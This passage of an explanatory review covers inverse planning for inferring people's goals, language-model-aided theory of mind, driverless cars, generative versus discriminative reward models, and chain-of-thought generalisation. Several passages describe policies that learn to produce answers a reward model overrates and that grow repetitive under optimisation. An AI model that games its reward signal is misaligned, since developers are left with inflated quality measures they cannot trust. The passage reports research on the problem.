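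The networks may have had some concept of preference despite these failures. They had learned the training tasks, including the one about preferences, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the test videos may have been too long for networks trained on short ones.

The Bayesian model infers each agent's preferences and efficiency, β, from the first eight videos. If it starts with a uniform prior over the agent's preference between two objects and the agent chooses the blue one eight times, it predicts blue next time with probability 9/10. For a new agent, the probability is 1/2. If the blue object is out of reach, the model removes it from the possible goals and rescales the other probabilities. An agent that keeps taking detours gets a low β, so the model does not rate another detour as unlikely.

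The comparison gives the Bayesian model two advantages. It received the objects' positions directly, while the networks worked from images. However, a version of the Bayesian model that first extracted positions from 3D scenes did about equally well on a related test. More importantly, the model's built-in assumptions are almost the same as the principles the benchmark tests. Its near-perfect scores show how much the right model of agents helps, but not how a machine could acquire one. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues acknowledge that such models get harder to build as environments and goals become more realistic.

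### Language models as parts of an inverse planner

Language models could reduce this work, because they can suggest goals that no engineer listed and estimate how likely an action is under each. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use a language model for almost every part of the process:

1. The language model extracts from a story what happened and what people did and said.
2. It proposes a small set of mental states that matter, such as a belief and a goal, and a few possible values for each.
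3. It estimates the separate probabilities, such as how likely a person with a given belief and goal is to act in a given way. Bayes' rule combines them.
4. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or an earlier event and repeats the calculation.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 0.50. The program then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses that she thinks are damaged, so Kavya's action is evidence that she believes they are fresh.

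AutoToM chooses between models by a score that rewards certainty and subtracts a small penalty for each extra mental state. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for an even choice between two. This can be risky because a model can be certain and wrong. In the example of the agent stepping left, the entropy is 0.37 with two goals and 0.85 when wandering is included. A preference for certainty could therefore favour a model that leaves out the right explanation, although AutoToM uses the score to choose which kinds of mental state to include, not which goals to list. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the program sometimes misses a relevant mental state, and that the language model can propose irrelevant hypotheses or misjudge the probabilities of similar ones.

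Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested a similar system, LAIP, on a scenario in which a person looks for lunch. The person starts near an open Chinese restaurant, walks past an open Mexican one, and reaches a room from which they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed. The person then goes back and eats Chinese food. The walk makes sense if the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second.

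GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, generated a list of 20 possible preferences. LAIP used it to estimate how likely each step was under each preference, then combined the estimates by Bayes' rule, which gave the correct preference a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o assigned that preference only 1.2% when prompted to assess the whole walk directly, and 11.9% when prompted to follow the same procedure in a single chain of thought. Two other prompting methods assigned increasing probability to the person liking Chinese food best, which matches where the person ate but not the route. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP's probability for the Japanese-first preference fell to 0.3%.

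In a more open-ended test, a character called Alice ate plain food three times, because she was ill or nothing else was available, and chose Thai food once. LAIP had to generate the possible preferences as well as judge them. It assigned a 37% probability to her true preferences for Thai and Indian food, while direct judgement assigned them 5% and plain or comforting food 62%.

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. They train a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos, then use the change in its probabilities to correct those of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. If training doubles the small model's probability for "open the cabinet" from 0.3 to 0.6, the large model's probability for that action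 also doubles, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

They tested this planner on MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about videos of a person searching for objects in a simulated apartment. Half of the questions are about the person's beliefs and half are about their goals. The table compares the accuracy (percent correct) of all three systems with that of language models that answer directly.

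| System | Test | With inverse planning | Language model alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | Average of five benchmarks | 80.9 | 63.4 (GPT-4o) | – |
| LAIP | MMToM-QA, goals, text only | 67.5 | 34.0 (GPT-4) | 74.0 |
| Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues | MMToM-QA, text only | 77.8 | 61.5 (DeepSeek-R1) | 82.5 |
| Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues | MMToM-QA, text and video | 81.3 | 44.0 (GPT-4V) | 93.0 |

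The first two rows are the cleanest comparisons because they test the same language model, or models from the same family, with and without the planner. AutoToM's gain was 31.5 points on MMToM-QA but only 4.5 on BigToM, a set of short stories such as Kavya's, where GPT-4o already scored 82.4% by itself. In the third row, DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, but that alone did not close the gap.

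Bayes' rule only partly explains the result in the last row. With the same planner but no correction from the small model, Llama 3.1 scored 69.4%. On questions where the person had just learned something new during the search, the correction raised its score from 21% to about 76%. An inverse planner needs realistic estimates of what people do, and a general language model did not supply them reliably.

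### New scenery and new rules

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues also moved the questions from the apartment to five settings absent from the small model's training, including outer space and a medieval castle. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.3% in the apartment to between 79.7% and 80.5%. This is weak evidence that the planner can handle novel situations, because the new settings were no harder. People search for an object in a castle much as they do in an apartment, and a version of the planner that used a 70-billion-parameter model with no household training scored 66.6% in the apartment and between 68.3% and 70.2% elsewhere.

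A better test changes the rules so that the same movement points to a different goal. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a game in which a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach one of four gems. The paper's system, LIRAS, uses a language model to turn the written rules into a small program that simulates the game. An inverse planner then uses this program to infer which gem the player wants.

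In one maze, the player walks past some nearby keys towards a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have taken the nearer keys. If a key can open several doors, the distant key also leads to gem A, so A and B become about equally likely. People and LIRAS both changed their answers accordingly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did the opposite, rating A and B about equally likely under the first rule and favouring B under the second.

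Ying and colleagues measured the correlation between each system's probabilities and people's average judgements across all the mazes. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement. The last column gives the correlation between two halves of the human group.

| Rule | LIRAS | o3 | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Two keys open one door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
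| One key opens every door of its colour | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| A key opens a door of a different colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Two players work as a team | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

LIRAS was more consistent, but o3, without a planner, did about as well under four of the five rules. LIRAS had a larger advantage in two older experiments. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck. LIRAS's inferences about what the student wanted had a correlation of 0.75 with people's judgements, compared with 0.45 for o3's.

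LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much smaller model than o3, to write its programs. When Ying and colleagues gave Gemini the finished program and asked the model itself to infer the goal, the correlations fell to between −0.11 and 0.57. So a system can have a correct description of the situation and still draw poor conclusions from it. LIRAS also had help that people often do without, since its instructions listed every possible action and rule, and the mazes consisted of squares that it could examine one at a time.

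Newer models still have uneven abilities. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on two tasks from psychology. In one, the Director Task, a person who cannot see all the objects gives an instruction, and the model must work out which object that person means. Without a chain of thought, the models ignored the person's viewpoint in 78% of trials, as children tend to do. Letting them reason first corrected this in several models.

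The second test uses animated triangles. In some animations, people usually see one triangle as trying to affect what the other thinks or feels. The models described such intentions much less often than most adults do, but their descriptions of simpler goal-directed movement and of random movement were close to the adult average. The model that seemed most like an adult on one test did not seem so on the other. Success on one test of theory of mind is therefore a poor guide to success on another, even for current models.

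### People who plan badly

The usual formula treats each action as a separate, slightly random choice, as if the person knew the best route and sometimes slipped. It doesn't account for the mistakes people make when they carefully carry out a bad plan.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an earlier version of the game with keys and gems. A player wants a blue gem behind two doors and uses the only key at hand to open the first. The player is now stuck, and should have collected two other keys before opening it. An observer who assumes good planning would not expect someone who wants the blue gem to open that door, but an observer who allows for short-sighted plans would take it as strong evidence that the player wants the blue gem.

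One model of goal inference assumes that an agent thinks ahead for a limited time, follows the partial plan it has found, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten games, six of which included detours or failures. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for inverse planning that treats mistakes as random slips. On games played by five people, the model ranked the right goal first 79% of the time when given three quarters of the moves.

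The improvement depends on knowing roughly how people plan. In a task where agents stack lettered blocks to spell a word, accuracy was 87% when the agents estimated their progress as the model assumed, but 43% when they used a cruder method. Part of this drop was unavoidable because these agents behaved more randomly, so their actions revealed less about their goals.

People also interpret others' actions differently from an ideal inverse planner. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 adults part of an agent's path as it collected components for an unknown product. Each component was available in several places, so there were many ways to make each product. The adults rated how likely each of four products was. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.765 with full inverse planning, which considers every possible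 plan, and 0.916 with a model biased towards plans that are easy to predict.

People and full inverse planning agreed least when the agent still had several components to collect and many paths were open. Over nine tasks, agreement tended to fall as the number of remaining components rose, with a correlation of −0.71. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people consider only a few obvious plans because they cannot evaluate them all. Their biased model replaces the probability of the actions given a plan with the probability of the plan given the actions. This is closer to the discriminative form, so people may combine discriminative and generative reasoning when they judge motives.

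Nakahashi and Yamada measured agreement with human observers, not whether the observers were right, so the result does not show that full inverse planning gives wrong answers. They also chose tasks on which the two models disagreed. If an agent really does plan perfectly, the full model may be right and the people wrong. A robot that has to infer what a person wants therefore needs a model of how people plan. To make its own movements understandable, it needs a model of how people interpret them.

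### The cost of inference

To interpret one action, an inverse planner may have to solve a planning problem for every goal it considers. Considering beliefs as well multiplies the work, since ten goals and ten beliefs make 100 combinations. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review from January 2026, lists high computational complexity as a weakness of the model-based approach and speed as an advantage of language models that answer directly.

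Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues compared the speed of two methods in the game with keys and gems. The standard method, which works out the best action for every situation, took an average of 154 seconds per observed step and still had not found a usable solution. Their own method, which extends each guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, took 0.86 seconds. In a computer-security task with 20 possible goals, their method took 28 seconds per step, which is too slow for many uses.

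LAIP makes a separate request to a language model for each hypothesis at each step, so 20 hypotheses and five steps require 100 requests. AutoToM saves work by discarding unlikely hypotheses early. Without this step, it uses 53% more text for about the same accuracy. But a discarded hypothesis may turn out to be right, so a designer has to weigh speed against that risk.

### Driving

Drivers have to judge motives in a fraction of a second. Around 2020, Gill Pratt, then head of the Toyota Research Institute, gave an example in an interview with Philip Ross, *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*. If a mother is standing at a red light holding a child's hand, Pratt is fairly sure she will not cross. Two teenagers with blue hair and skateboards are much more likely to. Pratt argued that a driver knows this from understanding what it is to be a parent or a teenager, not from having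 seen 100,000 similar cases. He considered predicting people the hardest part of automated driving, harder than perceiving the road or planning a route.

The example is ambiguous because a network could learn to associate visible features such as blue hair and skateboards with jaywalking. Pratt accepted this, but said that engineers would have to know in advance to train it on such cases. His colleague Wolfram Burgard added that people had tried rules of this kind and found them hard to adjust and sometimes contradictory. The case for modelling motives is stronger when appearance misleads. If the mother's bus is about to leave from the other side of the road, she may run, and a driver who thinks about what she wants can anticipate that.

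Engineers still make a similar argument. In February 2026, Tech Brew quoted Ed Olson, head of the driverless-car company May Mobility, as saying that collecting every rare situation as training data does not work because new ones keep appearing. He thinks cars that can reason about human behaviour will need much less data. He said current vision systems cope fairly well with odd objects, such as a disco ball carried down the street, and that the harder cases involve what people do.

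Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). But on November 11, California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

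The 82% reduction does not show that the cars are good at inferring motives, because a car can avoid most crashes by never drinking, texting or falling asleep. If lapses like these caused 90 of every 100 injury crashes by human drivers, and a driverless car avoided 95% of them, it would have 4.5 such crashes. Even if it did worse than people in the other, stranger situations, with 13.5 crashes to their 10, its total would be 18, or 82% fewer than the human total.

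The freeway incidents do not show that the cars lack a model of motives. A car might enter a construction zone because it failed to detect the barriers, because its map was out of date, or because it did not infer what the barriers were for. Going around the patrol cars looks more like a failure to infer what the officers wanted. A classifier could make that mistake if its training data contained few examples of police holding back traffic, and so could an inverse planner if its list of reasons for driving slowly did not include holding back the traffic behind.

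## Do AI judges that write out a judgement transfer better than those that output a score?

Developers of language models, like inverse planners, have to work out what people want, so that a model gives answers people would approve of. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers usually train another model, called a reward model, to rate them. Some reward models output only a score, while others write a verdict in words, often after reasoning about the answers.

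Judges that write out a judgement have often been more accurate on unfamiliar answers than judges that output a score, but this has led to only small improvements in the models trained with them.

### Why the inputs keep changing

A reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers, but the model it judges, called the policy, changes throughout training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the policy's answers increasingly differ from those in the collection, so the reward model has to extrapolate. No collection could cover every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens.

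Training also pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates one answer in 1,000, the error hardly matters at first, but it becomes common if the policy learns to produce such answers.

*CoRe* (2026) compared the features that a reward model computed for real and generated videos. The two groups hardly overlapped, with only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. Real videos had scores across the whole range, but the generated videos' features lay beyond those of the highest-scoring real videos, where the reward model had no training examples. The model gave these generated videos uniformly high scores. The image classifiers of Hein and colleagues similarly became more confident as inputs moved away from their training data.

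### A score or a verdict

The training data for a reward model usually consist of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. A discriminative reward model gives each answer a single score, r. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs one number. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. For a question q with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, this is

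loss = −log σ(r(q, a) − r(q, b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a is better. If a scores 3 and b scores 1, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. As with the softmax function, only the difference matters.

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts tokens. Given an instruction, a question and two answers, it predicts "A" or "B". *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version, in which the model writes a list of criteria, a check of the solution or a critique before giving its verdict.

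A "generative" judge here is a model that writes out its judgement. Unlike the generative classifiers for images and text, it does not compare p(x|y) across labels. In the statistical sense it is discriminative, like a language model asked whether an email is spam.

The two kinds of training are also closer than they look. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, consider a judge that chooses between "A" and "B" when "A" is correct. If d is the difference between the network's raw scores for the two tokens, the usual loss is −log σ(d), which has the Bradley-Terry form. They also use label smoothing, which gives a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong verdict. The loss then becomes

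−log σ(d) + εd

With ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 90%, whereas the unsmoothed loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%. So if the two kinds of judge transfer differently, the basic form of the loss is unlikely to be the reason.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

Wang, Gan and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same 400,000 preference pairs, starting from the same language models, with about 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the better answer. RewardBench and HHH-Alignment contain a different kind of data from the training set.

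| Reward model | Parameters | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 8 billion | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Generative | 8 billion | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 8 billion | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Discriminative | 3 billion | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Generative | 3 billion | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| GRAM | 3 billion | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The discriminative model scored 2.5 to 3 points higher than the plain generative one on familiar data and 1.1 to 6 points lower on unfamiliar data. These generative models output only one token, so written reasoning can't explain the difference.

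GRAM is a generative model that learns to write pairs of answers to each question before it learns any preferences. This extra stage of training models the answers themselves, but GRAM never uses their likelihoods to judge them. In a test on summaries, Wang, Gan and colleagues gave each model 5,000 labelled pairs. Accuracy was 56.5% for an ordinary reward model and 67.4% for a GRAM model whose first stage included no summaries. It rose to 71.6% when the first stage included some summaries and 74.7% when it used only summaries. The first stage therefore helped even without summaries, and helped more with them.

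The reward models also chose the best of up to 244 answers, and a separate reward model trained on more relevant data scored the chosen answer. Beyond about 54 answers, the simpler reward models' choices began to get worse, while GRAM was less affected. The decline occurs because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the reward model overrates.

Rewording is another way to make an answer unfamiliar. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on chat answers before and after various changes. Translating the answers significantly reduced 22 models' confidence in the better answer, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Only three of the 26 models were generative, and translation affected all three.

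The most informative comparison is between the language model Qwen3-8B, used directly as a judge, and a discriminative reward model built on it. The table gives the average loss of confidence divided by its standard deviation, so higher numbers are worse and negative numbers mean confidence rose.

| Change to the answers | Qwen3-8B as a generative judge | Discriminative model built on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
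| Translation | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Synonyms | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Greater length | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Headings and lists | 0.17 | −0.11 |

The generative judge did better than the discriminative model on new words but worse on new formats. The discriminative model had also received preference training that the generative judge had not, so the difference may not come from the form of the output.

### Critics that reason about unfinished solutions

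Written judgements show their clearest advantage under distribution shift in a related kind of model called a critic. A reward model judges a finished answer, while a critic reads a partial solution and estimates how likely the policy is to finish it correctly. Training can use these estimates to identify which steps helped or hurt.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, compared a critic that outputs a number directly with one that reasons in writing and then gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained both on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. To find the true chance of success, they had the policy finish each partial solution several times. The table gives the mean squared error of the critics' estimates.

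| Test problems | Shift | Discriminative | Generative | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage more than doubled as the problems became less familiar, although it was slightly smaller for science than for the AIME competition problems. Both critics had lower errors on AIME than on the kind of problem they were trained on, probably because the policy fails most AIME problems, so a low estimate is usually right. The relative figures are therefore more useful than the absolute errors.

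The generative critic's instructions also included the policy's size and average success rate. In a separate test, removing this information raised the critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058. If the two tests are comparable, the information accounts for about half of the critic's advantage on familiar problems, but it is less likely to explain most of the much larger reductions in error on MATH-500 and AIME.

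Better estimates produced a somewhat better policy. The policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the one trained with the discriminative critic and 50.2% for one trained by a standard method with no critic. Each round of training with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as with the discriminative critic.

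### Word prediction, reasoning and computation

A judge that writes its verdict differs from one that outputs a score in at least three ways. It reuses the layer that learned to predict words, it may reason in writing, and if it does, it performs more computation before it answers.

Reusing the word-prediction layer could help because it already connects the text to words such as "better" and "wrong", while a new scoring layer has to learn from preference data alone. The one-token judges of Wang, Gan and colleagues fit this idea, but their advantage could also come from reading both answers together, since the discriminative model scored each separately. A more direct test continued to train the discriminative model on word prediction while it learned preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for the larger model but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% for the smaller one.

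Relying on word probabilities can even do harm. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied two ways of getting a score from the same language model. An explicit reward model has a scoring layer, like the discriminative models above. An implicit one uses the probability of the answer itself:

r(q, a) = β log (π(a|q) / π₀(a|q))

Here π(a|q) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π₀(a|q) is its probability before training, and β is a constant. Training both with the Bradley-Terry loss usually leaves the implicit model less accurate. The paper rules out three explanations for this:

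- Implicit models have to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. In a test with networks of points, the task was to recognise a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it could not write a single correct route.
- Implicit models use the network's internal state at every token, including those in the middle of an answer, where the meaning is incomplete. Explicit models that also used these states did not show the same weakness.
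- Implicit models subtract the original model's log probability. Leaving out this step did not close the gap.

Razin and colleagues give a proof that supports rejecting the first explanation. An implicit model can score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin δ without making correct answers more than e^(δ/β) times as probable as before. If the original model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, the implicit model can reach that margin while writing a correct answer only about 2.7 times in a billion.

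They instead support the explanation that implicit models depend too much on particular words. Suppose training favours answers that start with "Yes". The probabilities of all possible first words add up to one, so "Certainly" may become less probable even though it means the same. In an explicit model, the effect of a training example on a new answer depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two are, and these representations tend to reflect meaning.

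Researchers trained models to prefer a few sentences that expressed agreement over a few that expressed disagreement. When the sentences were reworded, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. But word-level cues are not always a handicap, since after training on general chat, the implicit models judged mathematics and code more accurately than the explicit ones (72.0% against 62.1%).

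The paper also tested a generative judge that is asked whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. Like the explicit models, it was more robust to rewording than the implicit models. The problem therefore comes from making the score depend on the probabilities of the answer's own words, not from keeping the word-predicting layer.

The argument that extra computation helps comes from complexity theory. A network that outputs a score in one pass can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence, while written reasoning adds steps with every token. Shan and colleagues argue that estimating the chance of success can require more sequential steps than one pass allows. Consistent with this, their discriminative critics had similar errors at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while their generative critics improved with size.

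Reasoning needs the right training to be useful. The generative critic's error was 0.299 before training, 0.137 after it learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, and 0.051 after reinforcement learning on actual outcomes. GPT-5, without that training, had an error of 0.129. These results don't show whether reasoning helps because of its content or because of the extra computation. One could test this by training a critic to write equally long but meaningless text before its score.

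Training a judge to reason well in one field can make it worse in another. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a generative judge on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 96.4% on mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% on code, but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. The training rewarded only correct verdicts, so it gave the judge no direct feedback on its reasoning.

### Ranking answers and training a policy

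A judge that ranks answers more accurately can be only slightly better at providing rewards for training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preference examples. The generative models also learned from people's written explanations and reasoned before giving their verdicts. They were much better at ranking answers, but this advantage largely disappeared when the reward models were used for reinforcement learning.

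The paper's explanation is a mismatch between comparing and scoring. The generative judge learns to pick the better of two answers, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual solution is to compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the verdict "this one is better" as the reward. But that probability measures the judge's confidence rather than the answer's quality. Once the judge has written several sentences in favour of an answer, the probability is often close to 1, whether the difference in quality is large or small.

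A common training method makes this worse. For each group of answers to the same question, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.998 of beating the reference. After rescaling, their rewards are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same rewards, so training treats a meaningless difference of 0.001 like a difference of 0.8.

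Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead have the judge compare the answers with one another, or with a fixed set of reference answers, and use each answer's number of wins as its reward. The table shows the resulting policies' scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. The policy scored 27.4% before this training.

| Source of the reward | Judge with 3 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
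|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Generative, wins against other answers | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Generative, wins against reference answers | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| The same, majority of eight verdicts | 37.5% | 41.3% |

Counting wins clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. If extreme probabilities after reasoning were the main problem, removing the reasoning should have helped too, but doing so raised the smaller judge's score by only one point and slightly lowered the larger judge's score. Counting wins also uses more comparisons, since each answer in a group of eight is compared with seven others instead of one reference. The main experiments did not give discriminative models rewards based on rank, so those models might also achieve part of the gain.

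Another result suggests the mismatch is only part of the explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that either reasoned before giving a verdict or gave only a verdict. Their training method uses the verdict directly, without converting it into a score. The policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

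At every size, the judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight settings, a larger reference judge rated the policy trained with a verdict-only judge higher. The policies' best ratings differed by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning about two thirds of the time.

The reference judge may have favoured the verdict-only side, because it also gave only verdicts and belonged to the same family of models. A different judge compared some of the stories and preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to be conclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning itself is harmful.

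Comparing the reasoning judges with each other avoids some of these problems. An early version of one judge was 79.2% accurate and a later version was 82.3% accurate, but training with the earlier version produced a better policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that judges may learn reasoning that supports the right verdicts on their training stories but becomes unreliable as the policy's stories change, though they did not test this directly. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line, so even a highly rated policy had become very repetitive.

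### Moderation with a written policy

Content moderation involves a similar choice. A conventional moderation classifier learns fixed labels, such as "harassment", from examples. If a website changes its rules, its developers usually have to label new examples and retrain the classifier, as would the office that decided to count newsletters as spam.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight language models that classify content using a policy, or written set of rules, that the user supplies along with the content. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives its decision. Users can add a category or change a definition by editing the policy.

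OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once, and counted a decision as correct only if it was right under every policy. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would be right on all ten only 48% of the time. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better than the general-purpose models they came from and the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning. The differences between the models were smaller on public moderation datasets.

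OpenAI also reported that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computation. OpenAI's own moderation therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a reasoning model to examine. But if the classifiers miss a new kind of harmful content, the reasoning model never examines it.

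## Does step-by-step reasoning carry language models to new kinds of problem?

Written reasoning made some critic models more accurate on unfamiliar problems. But a language model can produce a chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its answer, in two ways. It may work out each step from the problem itself, or it may reproduce steps that usually go with similar-looking problems. Although both ways can produce the same text on familiar problems, reproducing familiar steps should usually fail on a new kind of problem.

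In experiments on small models, chains of thought have mostly failed on problems unlike those in the training data. Yet in 2026 the strongest models solved famous open problems in mathematics, whose solutions were not in any training data.

### Letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on puzzles built from two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main test, each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the final one.

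When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got the whole chain right every time. When both operations were familiar but the pair was new, they got 0.01% of chains right. With an operation they had never seen, they got none right.

The mistakes suggest that the models followed familiar routines. One model learned every pair except the letter replacement done twice. Applied to APPLE, that pair gives NCCYR and then APPLE again, because moving a letter 13 places through the alphabet twice returns it to where it started. On these problems, the model always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that it carried out the second step as in the most similar pair it had learned, which here would turn NCCYR into CCYRN.

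Another model learned only to replace the letters and then move the first one. When the test reversed the order, its final answers were always right but its intermediate strings were always wrong. Both orders produce the same final string, so the model could keep using the order it had learned and still reach CCYRN. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are correct.

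Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to reach four. Models trained on problems with a given number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting a stray symbol into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing an existing symbol.

### Why large models may differ

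Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning becomes a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But their training did little to favor a more general method, because two operations make only four ordered pairs, and a model can fit three of them by learning three separate routines. Kang and colleagues' video models also handled new combinations of objects badly until they had trained on many different combinations. Large language models train on a far greater variety of problems than the models in either study.

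The letter models also learned a new pair quickly from very few examples, which made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. This suggests that the networks had already learned much of what they needed but did not combine it until they were trained on examples of the new pair.

Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they trained two larger public models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. A larger network alone therefore does not remove the problem. But this further training was just as narrow, so the experiment doesn't test what a large model can do with everything else it has learned. The models also learned by imitating fixed solutions. Developers of current reasoning models use reinforcement learning as well, which can reward a model for checking its work and trying again.

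A theorem in the paper adds less than it seems to. It puts an upper limit on the average loss in the test:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible loss and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Once Δ exceeds 0.5, the limit is higher than B, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss. The theorem applies to any learner and does not imply that a large shift must cause failure.

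### A strategy that collapses

Pang and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that reinforcement learning also has problems with novelty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a public language model, to find several inputs that would make a simple function produce a given output. The model received the function's code, and a program checked only its final answers.

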